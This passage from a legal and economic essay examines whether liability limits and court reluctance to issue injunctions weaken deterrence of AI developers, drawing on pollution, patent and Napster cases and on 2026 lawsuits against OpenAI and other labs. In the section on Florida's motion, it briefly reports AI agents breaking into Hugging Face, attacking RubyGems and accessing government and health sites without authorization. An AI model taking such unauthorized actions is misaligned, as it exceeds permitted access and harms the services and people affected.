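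The delay also protected the managers responsible, who had died or retired by the time the news came out, or were not mentioned in the press. Shapira and Zingales conclude that reputation deters well when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but badly when it is delayed, dispersed and uncertain.

AI developers may have more to fear from a computer worm that took down hospitals than DuPont did from PFOA, because the harm would be immediate and very public. Lawsuits against AI developers are also moving faster than those against DuPont did. At the discount rate implied by the DuPont figures, a payment five years away is discounted by about 30%, and one 33 years away by 90%. Slower harms, such as a gradual effect on users' mental health, look more like the harm from PFOA.

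Reputation deters a company least in the cases where courts are most likely to limit what they collect. It works because customers can leave, and courts have little reason to spare a company whose customers can easily do so. When customers are stuck, the company loses less business from bad publicity and judges are more tempted to be lenient.

Managers have their own reasons for caution. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a manager has one job and often a large stake in a single employer, and would lose both in a collapse. If a limit on what courts collect keeps the company in business, the manager may keep both, though the board could still dismiss the people responsible. Shavell suggests that the threat of prison might deter people when the loss of their assets would not. That depends on whether prosecutors would bring charges.

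The best reason to think that a ceiling does limited damage is that nobody knows where it is. Suppose the developer in the example thinks that courts will probably collect only $0.8 billion but might collect all $5 billion. A 5% chance of full collection brings the average just above $1 billion. Under strict liability, that is enough to make the basic regime worth buying for a risk-neutral developer, so even a small chance of full collection can justify cheap precautions.

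It does much less for expensive ones. Under negligence, with the advanced regime as the standard, the developer needs more than $4 billion at stake on average, so it would have to believe full collection was about 76% likely.

A developer's incentives depend on its own estimate, which may be too optimistic. Trout sees overconfidence as a particular danger in a young industry with many venture-backed startups. An uncertain ceiling also gives developers a reason to persuade judges and politicians that they are indispensable.

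### Evidence from oil wells and chemical plants

Nobody has measured how a limit on what courts will collect affects AI developers, but economists have studied industries where the law changed how much companies could lose. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, examined oil and gas producers in Texas. Two-fifths of them took in less than about $86,000 a year. Sealing a single exhausted well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Unsealed wells can contaminate groundwater and leak methane. A small producer could therefore go bankrupt and leave its wells for someone else to seal.

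In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas producer to buy a bond, a kind of insurance that covers environmental costs the producer fails to pay. The rule took effect for each firm when its annual licence came up for renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months, so Boomhower could compare firms already under the rule with similar firms not yet under it.

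Many small producers left the industry. The share of all firms leaving rose from 9.2% in the year before the rule to 14.9% in the year it took effect. Among the smallest fifth, it rose from 16.5% to 28.3%, while among the largest fifth it barely changed. Output at the smallest 80% of firms fell by about 5%. The number of unsealed wells abandoned by departing firms fell from about 16 a month to about 3.

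Violations of water-protection rules fell by a little under a quarter after the law passed. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. To check whether a national trend was responsible, Boomhower compared Texas with Louisiana and still found a 51% fall in blowouts. Blowout records are hard to match to individual firms, so it is less clear which firms improved.

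The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that violations fell noticeably among small drillers and did not meaningfully change among large ones. This fits the formula, because the bond raised the amount at stake only for firms that could not have paid before. Part of the improvement came from the worst small drillers leaving the business, which has no close parallel among the few frontier developers.

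Companies can also transfer risk to a financially weaker company. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-revenue oil and gas wells are especially likely to pass to low-revenue firms. Transferred wells keep producing similar amounts, but their new owners are less likely to seal them.

The study by Akey and Appel is closer to an enforcement ceiling, because the limit came from a court and protected companies that may have had plenty of money. The 1980 Superfund law makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Federal appeals courts disagreed about when the government could collect from a parent company if the subsidiary that ran the site was insolvent. In 1998 the Supreme Court resolved the disagreement in *United States v. Bestfoods*, ruling that parents generally have to pay only if they ran the polluting plant themselves or abused the legal separation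 between the two companies.

The ruling gave parent companies new protection in some parts of the country and changed much less in the rest, where courts already took a narrow view of parents' liability. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas, with about half in each, using the emissions the plants reported to the government from 1994 to 2003. The plants belonged to nearly 7,000 parent companies.

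In the five years after the ruling, the amount of toxic waste that newly protected plants released into the ground rose by 5% to 9% relative to other plants. The newly protected plants also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. Their output and employment did not measurably change, so these companies were taking less care.

The increase in pollution came mostly from subsidiaries in poor financial health and from parents that were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities. It also came mainly from companies where executives' pay gave them more to gain from a volatile share price, which is a reason to doubt that managers will be more cautious than shareholders. The 5% to 9% increase is modest, but the ruling closed off only one way to collect from the parents and left the subsidiaries fully liable. Investors valued the limit,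 and shares in the parents most exposed to these clean-up costs gained about 1% around the Supreme Court's oral argument, before the justices had ruled.

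## When courts decline to order a business to stop

An injunction can prevent harm that a developer could never pay for. But it can also end a profitable business overnight, so a judge worried about a collapse has more reason to refuse it than any other remedy. Refusing is also legally easy, because no plaintiff is entitled to an injunction, even after proving a loss.

### What a plaintiff has to show

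The main federal test for a permanent injunction, the kind a court issues after the plaintiff has won, comes from a patent dispute. MercExchange owned a patent on a way of selling goods online and tried to license it to eBay, but they could not agree on terms. A jury found that eBay had infringed the patent, but the trial judge refused to order eBay to stop, largely because MercExchange had been willing to license its patents. An appeals court reversed, applying its general rule that courts should issue an injunction against a proven infringer except in exceptional circumstances.

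In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), which WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, reproduces in full, the Supreme Court rejected both approaches as too rigid. It held that a plaintiff must show four things:

1. The plaintiff has suffered an irreparable injury.
2. Money and other ordinary legal remedies would not make up for that injury.
3. An order is justified once the court has compared the hardship to each side.
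4. An order would not harm the public interest.

A judge would consider the cost of a developer's collapse under the third and fourth points. The third covers losses to the developer and its owners, and the fourth covers harm to customers and arguably to suppliers and national security. So a judge can agree that a developer broke the law and that money will not repair the injury, and still decline to order the developer to stop. The plaintiff would keep a claim for damages, which they would lose if the judge ruled that the developer owed no duty of care.

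Judges can also issue a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is pending. The test for granting one comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008). Environmental groups said that Navy sonar training off southern California was injuring whales and dolphins and that the Navy should have studied the effects properly first. Lower courts ordered the Navy to switch off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, instead of the Navy's own limit of 200 yards.

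The justices lifted that restriction. They held that a plaintiff must be likely to win the case and to suffer irreparable harm without the order, and that the balance of hardship and the public interest must favour the order. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that even if the sonar caused irreparable harm, the need to train sailors to find submarines plainly outweighed it. That was enough to decide the case, so the Court never ruled on whether the Navy had broken the law.

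The requirement that harm be "likely" is a serious obstacle for plaintiffs trying to prevent a rare disaster. In the earlier worked example, disaster was unlikely even if the developer took no precautions, with a risk of only 2%. In dissent, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg favored a sliding scale that would let a plaintiff with a very strong case get an order by showing a smaller chance of harm. Under the majority's test, plaintiffs might have to argue that exposure to the risk is an injury in itself.

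Another part of Roberts's reasoning is more helpful to plaintiffs. He thought it relevant that the Navy had used sonar in those waters for 40 years and was not starting a new activity with completely unknown effects. The developer of a new kind of AI agent could not make that argument.

Roberts also deferred to senior officers about what the Navy needed. A developer with military customers would probably seek similar support from officers, though a judge could reasonably ask how the Pentagon managed after ending its contracts with Anthropic.

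### Copper smelters and a cement plant

State courts apply their own versions of these tests, and they were comparing hardships long before *eBay*. The classic refusal is *Madison v. Ducktown Sulphur, Copper & Iron Co*, decided by the Supreme Court of Tennessee in 1904. Two companies smelting copper at Ducktown burned the ore in the open on layers of wood to drive out the sulphur, and the smoke killed trees and crops on small farms several miles away. *Ducktown Smoke*, a dissertation on the litigation, records that fifty square miles of forest were stripped for fuel. One farmer testified that the smoke was damaging his wife's health and his crops, and that he would have to leave if it continued.

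The farmers asked for an order that would have closed the smelters. An intermediate appeals court granted it, but the state supreme court reversed. It noted that the farms were together worth less than $1,000, while the smelters were worth nearly $2 million, about half of all the taxable property in the county. The district's population had grown from 200 to about 12,000, and almost all of them depended on copper. The judges accepted that open burning was the only known way to treat this ore. One company had spent $200,000 trying to eliminate the smoke.

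The court still made the companies pay damages, which it called a matter of absolute right once a plaintiff had proved an injury. It worried that the farmers might not be able to collect, because both companies had mortgaged their property. It therefore refused the injunction only on condition that each company post a bond guaranteeing payment to the farmers suing it. A judge who is afraid to close an AI developer could similarly demand security for harm the developer might later cause, up to the amount an insurer would guarantee.

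Some of the farmers had also waited ten years to sue one company over its smoke, while that company spent several hundred thousand dollars on its plant. The court held that they had lost any claim to an order by waiting. Such a rule benefits a fast-growing business, since the longer its victims wait, the more there is to lose by stopping it.

New York's highest court was slower to accept this kind of comparison. In 1913 it upheld an order against a pulp mill that had cost more than $1 million, although the mill's pollution did little damage to the farm downstream. The court held that any substantial continuing harm entitled a neighbour to an injunction, and that harm worth $100 a year was substantial.

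The New York Court of Appeals ended that rule in *Boomer v Atlantic Cement Co* (1970). The defendant ran a cement plant near Albany that had cost more than $45 million and employed over 300 people. Dust and vibration from the plant had done $185,000 of permanent damage to seven neighbours' property. *Judicially Licensed Pollution*, a law review comment on the case, notes that the trial judge had refused an injunction because of the size of the investment and the plant's benefit to the public. The Court of Appeals ordered an injunction that would end once the company had paid the neighbours for all their past and future losses.

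The majority also considered ordering the plant to close in 18 months unless the company had controlled the dust by then. It rejected this partly because cleaner methods would depend on research by the whole cement industry. If none had appeared after 18 months, the majority wrote, a court "would be hard put to close down this one cement plant". The judges were acknowledging the time-inconsistency problem from the previous section, since they did not believe a court would carry out the threat. They added that controlling air pollution was the government's job and that public health agencies could still seek orders of their own.

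Judge Matthew Jasen, dissenting, wrote that the majority was "licensing a continuing wrong" by letting the company harm its neighbours for a fee. He would have given the company the 18 months. He also thought the company had brought the hardship on itself, because it had known about the neighbours when it chose the site. The New York Supreme Court's trial opinion, *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement Co* (1967), records that the company had spent more than $40 million on the plant before production began. An AI developer that signs up hospitals after learning that its model is dangerous would be open to the same criticism.

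Judge Jasen, who dissented in *Boomer*, accepted damages in place of an order to stop when the defendant mainly served the public. New York courts had done this with the city's elevated railways, which could keep running if they compensated the owners of the buildings beside the tracks. Jasen saw the cement plant as a purely private business. Even his dissent would therefore help a developer whose models run essential services avoid an order to stop.

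### What a plaintiff loses when money replaces the order

Seaman (2016), in *Permanent Injunctions in Patent Litigation After eBay*, distinguishes injunctions from damages using terms from a 1972 article by Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed. An injunction protects a right with a property rule, under which anyone who wants to override the right must buy the owner's consent at a price the owner accepts. Damages protect it with a liability rule, under which anyone may override the right but must pay a price set by a court.

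Under the old New York rule, the cement company would have had to persuade its neighbours to let the plant run. They could have held out for far more than $185,000, because closing would have cost the company tens of millions. The *Boomer* majority took away that bargaining power.

Losing bargaining power does not necessarily make anyone less safe. Suppose a plant earns its owner $5 million a year and does $50,000 of harm. A company that has to pay for the harm will keep the plant open and buy any filter that costs less than the harm it prevents, which is the best result for everyone taken together. An unconditional order to stop could close the plant if the neighbours demanded too much money to waive it.

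But the damages have to cover all the harm, and in *Boomer* they did not. The award compensated seven owners for damage to their property, while Jasen pointed out that fine dust was also dangerous to the health of the general public. The company was also to pay once for all future harm, so it would owe nothing more for dust it emitted afterwards. If a $100,000 filter would have prevented $150,000 of the damage, the company would have had a good reason to buy it before paying the judgment but none afterwards.

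The lower courts had awarded only past losses and left the neighbours to sue again whenever they suffered more. That would have preserved the company's incentive to pollute less, but it would have led to repeated lawsuits. The majority expected the risk of paying permanent damages to push cement plant owners to look for cleaner methods. That is a fair point about other plants, but a company that has already paid no longer faces that risk.

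Courts can deal with these gaps by counting more of the victims and charging for harm as it occurs, but that does not help when the harm is more than the company can pay. The law partly recognises this, because judges can treat a defendant's inability to pay as an irreparable injury. Seaman found that about 5% of the patent decisions that granted an injunction and specified the injury relied on this reason. If a frontier developer risked a disaster it could not pay for, the first two parts of the *eBay* test would therefore strongly favour stopping it, while the last two would weigh heavily against doing so.

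### When judges did not hold back

Three years after the farmers lost in Tennessee, Georgia won its case against the same smelters in the U.S. Supreme Court. Georgia had sued because the smoke was crossing the border and Tennessee would not regulate the companies. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907), the Court held that it would order the companies to stop discharging the fumes.

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, conceded that Georgia owned very little of the affected land and that its losses in money might be small. The usual grounds for an injunction would have been missing in a suit between private citizens. But the Court said a state has "the last word" on whether its mountains keep their forests and its people breathe pure air. Holmes called this a "fair and reasonable demand" in a passage quoted in Legal Planet's *The Supreme Court's Earliest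 Pollution Cases* (2022). He left Georgia to judge whether the suit would do its own citizens more harm than good.

The two Ducktown cases are close to a controlled comparison, since the companies and the smoke were the same but the plaintiffs were different. A state attorney general who sues an AI developer can cite *Tennessee Copper* to argue that a court should not weigh the state's interest as if it were one customer's complaint. That argument would be strongest in a state with few of the developer's employees, as Georgia had few of the smelters' workers. But it is weaker now than in 1907, because Holmes was settling a dispute across a state border that no other court or agency could resolve.

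The smelters never had to close. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the companies time to install equipment to capture the fumes, which they went on to turn into sulphuric acid and sell. Tennessee Copper settled with Georgia. The other company did not, and in *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co* (1915) the Court allowed it to operate only on the Court's terms. According to *This Day in History*, an environmental history calendar, these included a cut in pollution and inspections by a Vanderbilt University professor.

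So the Tennessee court had relied on a belief that soon proved wrong, that the companies had no other way to work. One company had already spent heavily on experiments, so the threat of an order may not fully explain the change. Still, a judge should be wary when a developer says it cannot make a model safer, because a developer facing an order has much more reason to look for a way.

In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the Supreme Court stopped a dam that was almost complete. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, was building the Tellico Dam when a biologist discovered the snail darter, a three-inch fish, in the river that the dam would flood. The Endangered Species Act of 1973 required federal agencies to ensure that their projects did not wipe out an endangered species. The trial judge found that the dam would probably wipe out the snail darter, but refused to stop the project at such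 a late stage. The Supreme Court ordered a halt, although Congress had spent more than $100 million on the dam. The majority read the statute as protecting species "whatever the cost", so judges could not weigh the cost of stopping the dam against the harm to the fish. In 1979 Congress exempted the dam from the law, and the agency filled the reservoir.

Few statutes require courts to grant an injunction. The Patent Act says that courts "may" grant one, and the Supreme Court held in *eBay* that this word preserves a judge's discretion. The Court had read the Clean Water Act similarly in 1982, when it let the Navy continue dropping bombs into the sea off Puerto Rico while it applied for the permit the Act required. Negligence law does not tell judges when to grant an injunction, so in a negligence suit against an AI developer they would have plenty of room to weigh the hardship to each side.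 A statute that banned the release of any model that had failed a particular test would give them much less room.

Napster is the clearest example of a company destroyed by a court order. Its service launched in 1999 and let tens of millions of people copy songs from one another's computers. Record companies sued, and in 2000 a federal judge ordered Napster to stop helping users copy their music. She gave little weight to its argument that the order would put it out of business. In 2001 an appeals court narrowed the order, making the record companies identify the infringing files, but upheld most of her reasoning. Napster asked to pay royalties instead of facing an injunction, which is roughly what the cement company got in *Boomer*. The appeals judges refused and saw no great public injury in stopping the service. Napster could not block the songs well enough to satisfy the trial judge.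 It went offline in July 2001 and filed for bankruptcy the following year.

Copyright law did not require this result, since it too says that courts "may" grant injunctions. But courts at that time presumed that copyright infringement caused irreparable harm, a presumption that *eBay* later undermined. Napster also had very little revenue, so a promise to pay royalties was not worth much. Probably most important, the public had substitutes. Napster's users lost a free and convenient service, but they could still buy the same songs in shops.

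The availability of substitutes is the factor most likely to differ between AI cases. While several developers offer similar models, a judge can treat an order against one of them much as the judges treated Napster's closure, perhaps delaying it so that customers can switch. If one developer were far ahead, its customers would have fewer good alternatives, and their position would be closer to that of the 12,000 people at Ducktown.

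### What happened to patent injunctions after *eBay*

Seaman searched for every decision between May 2006 and December 2013 in which a patent holder had won in federal trial court and requested a permanent injunction that the infringer opposed. He found 218, and judges granted the injunction in 72.5% of them. An earlier study he cites put the rate before *eBay* at 95%.

| Decisions | Injunctions granted | Number of decisions |
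|---|---|---|
| All | 72.5% | 218 |
| Patent holder competed with the infringer | 84% | 179 |
| Patent holder did not compete | 21% | 39 |
| Patent holder was a patent assertion entity | 16% | 25 |
| Any other patent holder | 80% | 193 |
| Patent covered a small component of the product | 14% | 14 |
| Drug patents | 92% | 25 |
| Medical device patents | 65% | 34 |
| Software patents | 53% | 36 |

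Patent assertion entities, often called patent trolls, make their money mainly by suing over patents or licensing them. Justice Anthony Kennedy warned in *eBay* that such firms could use the threat of an injunction to charge exorbitant fees, especially when the patent covered only a small part of a product. Trial judges seem to have heeded his warning. Of the factors Seaman tested, competition between the two sides best predicted whether a judge granted an injunction, even after controlling for the technology and the court.

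The medical device cases are more relevant to a developer's collapse. Judges denied an order to 10 of the 32 device makers that sued a competitor, often because patients or doctors relied on the infringing product. In one case, a judge let CIBA Vision keep selling contact lenses that infringed a Johnson & Johnson patent because stopping sales would have hurt millions of wearers. In another, the judge gave weight to the infringer's investment of more than $250 million and the jobs of over 150 employees. Across all 60 refusals, judges found that hardship weighed against an order in 30 and that the public interest did in 31, including some where both did.

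Judges granted injunctions against 77% of wilful infringers and 70% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. If the same held in tort cases, proof that a developer had been reckless would help victims win punitive damages but might do little to get the model withdrawn.

These figures probably make courts look readier to grant orders than they are, because plaintiffs who expect a refusal may not ask. Patent assertion entities brought perhaps almost half of all patent suits but appear in only 12% of the decisions Seaman studied. Acri's later *Injunctive Relief in Patent Cases*, which covers suits from 2000 to 2023, finds that *eBay* reduced the number of both requests and grants. However, *Patent Injunctions on Appeal* (Holte and Seaman 2017) finds that the specialist patent appeals court nearly always upheld injunctions that trial judges had granted and was less likely to uphold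 refusals. A judge who wants to avoid reversal in a patent case is therefore safer granting the order.

A patent assertion entity struggles to show irreparable injury because it wants licence fees, which a court can order the infringer to pay. Authors who are willing to license their books to an AI developer have much the same difficulty. Parents suing over a child's death do not have this difficulty, and neither does a state trying to prevent a cyberattack, even though they don't compete with the developer either. If courts refuse their requests, the more likely reason is that other people depend on the product, as was the case for the device makers.

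### The BlackBerry case

*NTP v. Research In Motion* shows how much a threatened order can be worth even when the court never enforces it. NTP, a small Virginia company that held patents on wireless email but sold no products, sued Research In Motion, the Canadian maker of the BlackBerry. In 2002 a jury found that Research In Motion had wilfully infringed the patents. The trial judge awarded about $54 million and issued an injunction against the BlackBerry service in the United States, but suspended the injunction while the company appealed.

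By the time the appeals had mostly failed, BlackBerrys had become standard equipment in the federal government. The Justice Department told the court that the injunction must not cut off government users. A federal statute supported this position by giving patent holders a claim for compensation, but no injunction, when someone uses their invention for the government. NTP was willing to exempt government users, but the department doubted that Research In Motion could easily tell them apart from other users and asked for time to work out how.

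The government intervened only to protect its own phones, which would not have saved the service for ordinary customers. At a hearing in February 2006, the judge put off a decision on the injunction. A week later, Research In Motion paid NTP $612.5 million to end the case. Part of the increase over the original award covered royalties on several more years of sales. The company paid much of the rest to remove the risk of a shutdown, even though the Patent Office was then in the process of rejecting NTP's patents.

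Research In Motion had reason to take the threat seriously, because courts still followed the general rule in favour of injunctions. The Supreme Court decided *eBay* about ten weeks after the settlement. Under the new test, a firm like NTP would probably have failed to get an injunction, and Research In Motion could have held out for a much smaller settlement.

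## Court orders sought against AI developers

On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models without independent safety guardrails. The order would interrupt OpenAI's main work, as the order the Tennessee farmers sought would have stopped the copper smelters.

### Florida's motion

The motion is part of the suit that Florida filed against OpenAI and Sam Altman in state court in Highlands County in June. The state accuses them of negligence, of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety and of creating a public nuisance. OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that the claims depended on a federal law about children's data, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). In September a federal judge found that the court had no jurisdiction and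 sent the case back, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

Florida's chances may be better in state court. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who face a concrete injury that a ruling could remedy, but state courts do not have to follow this rule. OpenAI relied on it when a Hawaii man asked a federal court to bar the company from operating in the state, arguing that he had alleged only possible future harms, which such an order would not remedy (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). Florida courts have also often presumed irreparable harm when a government body sues to enforce a law.

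The June suit, by the account in EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, sought rulings on how OpenAI markets ChatGPT and handles children's data. The September motion goes much further. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, lists its requests, which include:

- no new models without independent guardrails;
- no use of ChatGPT by minors in Florida;
- no collection of data from children under 13 without parental consent;
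- no misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety, reliability or accuracy;
- limits on the chatbot's human-like manner, such as its use of the first person, and on prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Much of Florida's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures about its agents. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the state cites an attack on RubyGems (a service that distributes software code), attempted hacks of US government websites, and an agent's unauthorized access to an Australian health department site. It also relies on an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behavior. Walker and Lotz (2026) note in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

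OpenAI can use that last fact to argue that serious harm is unlikely. Florida's best reply is that small risks add up over many incidents. If 20,000 incidents each had an independent one in 10,000 chance of doing serious damage, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 86%. The real odds are unknown, but a judge who requires harm to be likely should consider all the incidents together.

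Florida also uses the company's public statements against it. In the motion, the state calls this a rare case in which the defendants themselves have endorsed the order, and says they "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus asked his sailors to do so that he could not steer toward the Sirens. Uthmeier said that if Altman meant what he had said about slowing down, he could join the request.

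This is a clever answer to a plea of hardship, since a company that has asked for a slowdown can't easily call one ruinous. But a slowdown that binds one developer alone hurts it much more than one that binds everyone, because its customers and investors can move to rivals. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Walker and Lotz that the company wanted policies "that apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company". For a similar reason, the New York judges in *Boomer* declined to close one cement plant over a problem the whole industry shared.

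By the time of the motion, OpenAI had announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that the pause came after Florida's filing. This timing fits the June suit better than the September motion, so the request for an injunction probably did not cause the pause. In court, OpenAI can argue that no emergency exists while training is paused, and Florida can argue that an order would burden OpenAI little and would prevent it from reversing that decision.

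In mid-November, Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) still listed the motion as under deliberation, and no ruling has surfaced since.

The ban on new models looks hardest to win. Florida's consumer protection claims concern what OpenAI tells Floridians and how it treats their children, and OpenAI could train a model without deceiving anyone. The nuisance claim fits better, but the state would have to tie the agents' conduct to harm in Florida. OpenAI also trains its models elsewhere, and a county judge may hesitate to control work in other states. OpenAI could also argue hardship by citing the Florida Attorney General's own *Complaint* (2026), which states that AI accounts for over a third of US market value.

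Florida has one advantage over private plaintiffs, which is that its court rules let a judge waive the injunction bond when the state is the plaintiff. Anyone who wins an injunction before trial normally has to post this bond, which covers the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be a mistake. For a freeze on OpenAI, the bond could run to billions of dollars.

### Changing a developer's practices or stopping its work

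California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California calls this a public nuisance and wants OpenAI to change its practices and surrender profits.

An order to change practices is easier to win than an order to stop, mainly because it causes less hardship for the court to weigh against the harm it would prevent. Users keep the service, suppliers keep their customer, and the developer pays for better containment and testing. An engineer's salary or a few weeks' delay is a small burden compared with the risk of another break-in. Judges are also supposed to fit an order to the violation. If the violation was poor containment, an order for better containment fits, whereas a ban on all new models would also stop lawful work.

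Such an order is harder to write, though, because a judge can punish a company for disobeying only if the company could tell what the order required. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order telling LabMD, a medical testing company, to run a reasonable data-security program. The judges thought the standard too vague to enforce. An order requiring "independent guardrails" could fail for the same reason unless Florida specifies who must test a model, for what, and what result blocks its release.

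A well-written order to change practices can close a company that cannot comply, as happened to Napster when it failed to block enough songs. Florida has requested this kind of order, since OpenAI could resume development once it had the guardrails. The Supreme Court's order against the Tennessee smelters likewise let them operate on conditions. This is probably the best kind of order for plaintiffs to seek against a developer that other people depend on, because the judge can present a shutdown as the developer's own choice.

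California's demand that OpenAI hand over its profits may bring in less than it appears to. OpenAI is spending more than it takes in, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was experimental, so it had earned nothing. The state could argue that OpenAI's gain was the money it saved on safeguards. But taking back savings is a weak deterrent by itself. If a developer saves $50 million by skipping a precaution and has a 50% chance of having to hand the money back, it comes out $25 million ahead on average.

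Four nonprofits went much further on 12 November, when they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco and asked a judge to stop all of them from developing or deploying new models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups rely on California's unfair competition law. They object to five practices, including letting AI systems improve themselves, pursuing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. Like Florida, they quote the companies' leaders, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a one in four chance that AI's future goes very badly.

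Suing every leading American developer at once addresses Pusateri's complaint that Florida had singled out one company. It also lets customers keep all the models they have now. The harm would first reach investors and suppliers, who have paid for data centers expecting better models. A long freeze could still ruin Anthropic, because the company would still owe most of what it has promised its suppliers.

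The nonprofits face legal problems that Florida and California do not. They have to show that they lost money or property, and the loss they claim is the resources they diverted from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, when a doctors' association sued the insurer Aetna. If the groups want a freeze before trial, they would have to post security for the losses of five very large companies. California judges can also decline to issue an order under the unfair competition law if it would require them to decide complex economic policy, which they prefer to leave to legislators and agencies. A judge could refuse the freeze on that ground without discussing whether the models are dangerous.

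### What judges have granted and refused

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the change before trial because he had not shown that he was likely to win, but she offered him an early trial. She thought it was a close question whether his early donations had created a charitable trust. If they had, she wrote, the balance of hardship would favor him, since co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had promised not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. Concern for the company therefore had little to do with her refusal.

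Musk sought up to $134 billion from OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, most of it from OpenAI, and lost the case in May 2026. The claim was for nearly everything OpenAI had, and it still reached trial, which counts against the idea that judges will dispose of ruinous claims early. The delay also mattered, because in October 2025 OpenAI had already finished the restructuring that Musk wanted to prevent.

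In March 2025 Eumi Lee, another federal judge in northern California, refused to stop Anthropic from training its models on song lyrics while several music publishers pursued a copyright suit. She found that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm and that the scope of their request was unclear. Anthropic had already agreed to keep the filters that prevent its Claude models from reproducing the publishers' lyrics.

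In November 2025 Lee barred OpenAI from using the name "Cameo" for a feature that put users' likenesses into AI videos. Cameo is also the name of a company that sells personalized videos by celebrities. OpenAI renamed the feature and kept offering it.

The cases differed in law as well as in cost. After *eBay*, copyright owners have to prove irreparable harm. Congress restored a presumption of such harm for trademark owners in 2020, so Cameo had an easier case to make.

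Another company, IYO, won an order that stops OpenAI from using the name of IO Products, a hardware company it had bought. *OpenAI Tells 9th Circ. TM Injunction Is 'Based On Guesses'* (Atkins, 2025) reports OpenAI's objection that the order rested on speculation about products it had not yet released. If OpenAI is right, a judge was willing to act on a prediction when the order placed little burden on the company. Plaintiffs who fear a catastrophe also have to rely on predictions, but the order they want would be far more burdensome.

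Apple's dispute with OpenAI could lead to an order that restricts some of OpenAI's work without stopping the rest. Apple has accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, and OpenAI has countersued, according to CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. A judge in such a case can forbid the use of particular information or keep particular employees off a project. In 2017, when the self-driving car company Waymo accused Uber of using stolen files, Judge William Alsup ordered Uber to return the files and barred the engineer who had taken them from working on the laser sensors at issue. He let the rest of Uber's self-driving program continue.

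### Destroying a model

At the end of a copyright case, a court may impose a harsher remedy by ordering the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to reproduce them. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked for the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its work. No US court appears to have ordered a frontier developer to destroy a model.

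Whether the statute covers a model depends partly on whether the weights contain copies of the works. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics they had memorized, but a London court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the pictures used to train it. A US judge who followed the Munich court could still weigh the harm to users and award damages instead of ordering destruction, because the statute provides only that a court "may" order it.

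Companies have deleted models before, though only small ones. The Federal Trade Commission has required such deletions in settlements, for example with Everalbum, which built facial recognition from its users' photos, and with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data. These deletions did not threaten anyone outside the companies. In *Bartz*, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book files but kept its models.

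Authors would probably gain more from the threat of having a model destroyed than from its destruction. They would get nothing from a deleted model, while a developer would pay a great deal to keep it, as Research In Motion paid to keep the BlackBerry running. Victims of a dangerous model might want it deleted so that a careless buyer could not acquire the weights in a bankruptcy. But deletion would also destroy the asset most likely to fund their compensation. A judge could reduce this conflict by giving the developer time to train a replacement under supervision.

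### Two judges on the threat of ruin

Developers have already argued in court that a loss would stop AI development. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, 13 authors sued Meta for training its models on their books. Meta contended that the public would suffer if developers could not use copyrighted text without paying. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria called the idea that adverse copyright rulings would stop the technology "ridiculous". He expected the companies to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from AI, and reasoned that they would find a way to pay the authors if they needed the books as badly as they said.

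Chhabria nonetheless ruled for Meta, because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that its models harmed the market for their books. His remarks on ruin therefore did not decide the case. They also concerned a cost that developers could absorb by buying licenses, an option that a developer facing a trillion-dollar judgment for a computer worm would not have.

Judge Amit Mehta took potential harm to others much more seriously in the government's antitrust case over Google's search engine. He had found in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly, partly by paying companies such as Apple and Firefox's developer, Mozilla, to make Google the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to order the sale of Google's Chrome browser and to ban the payments.

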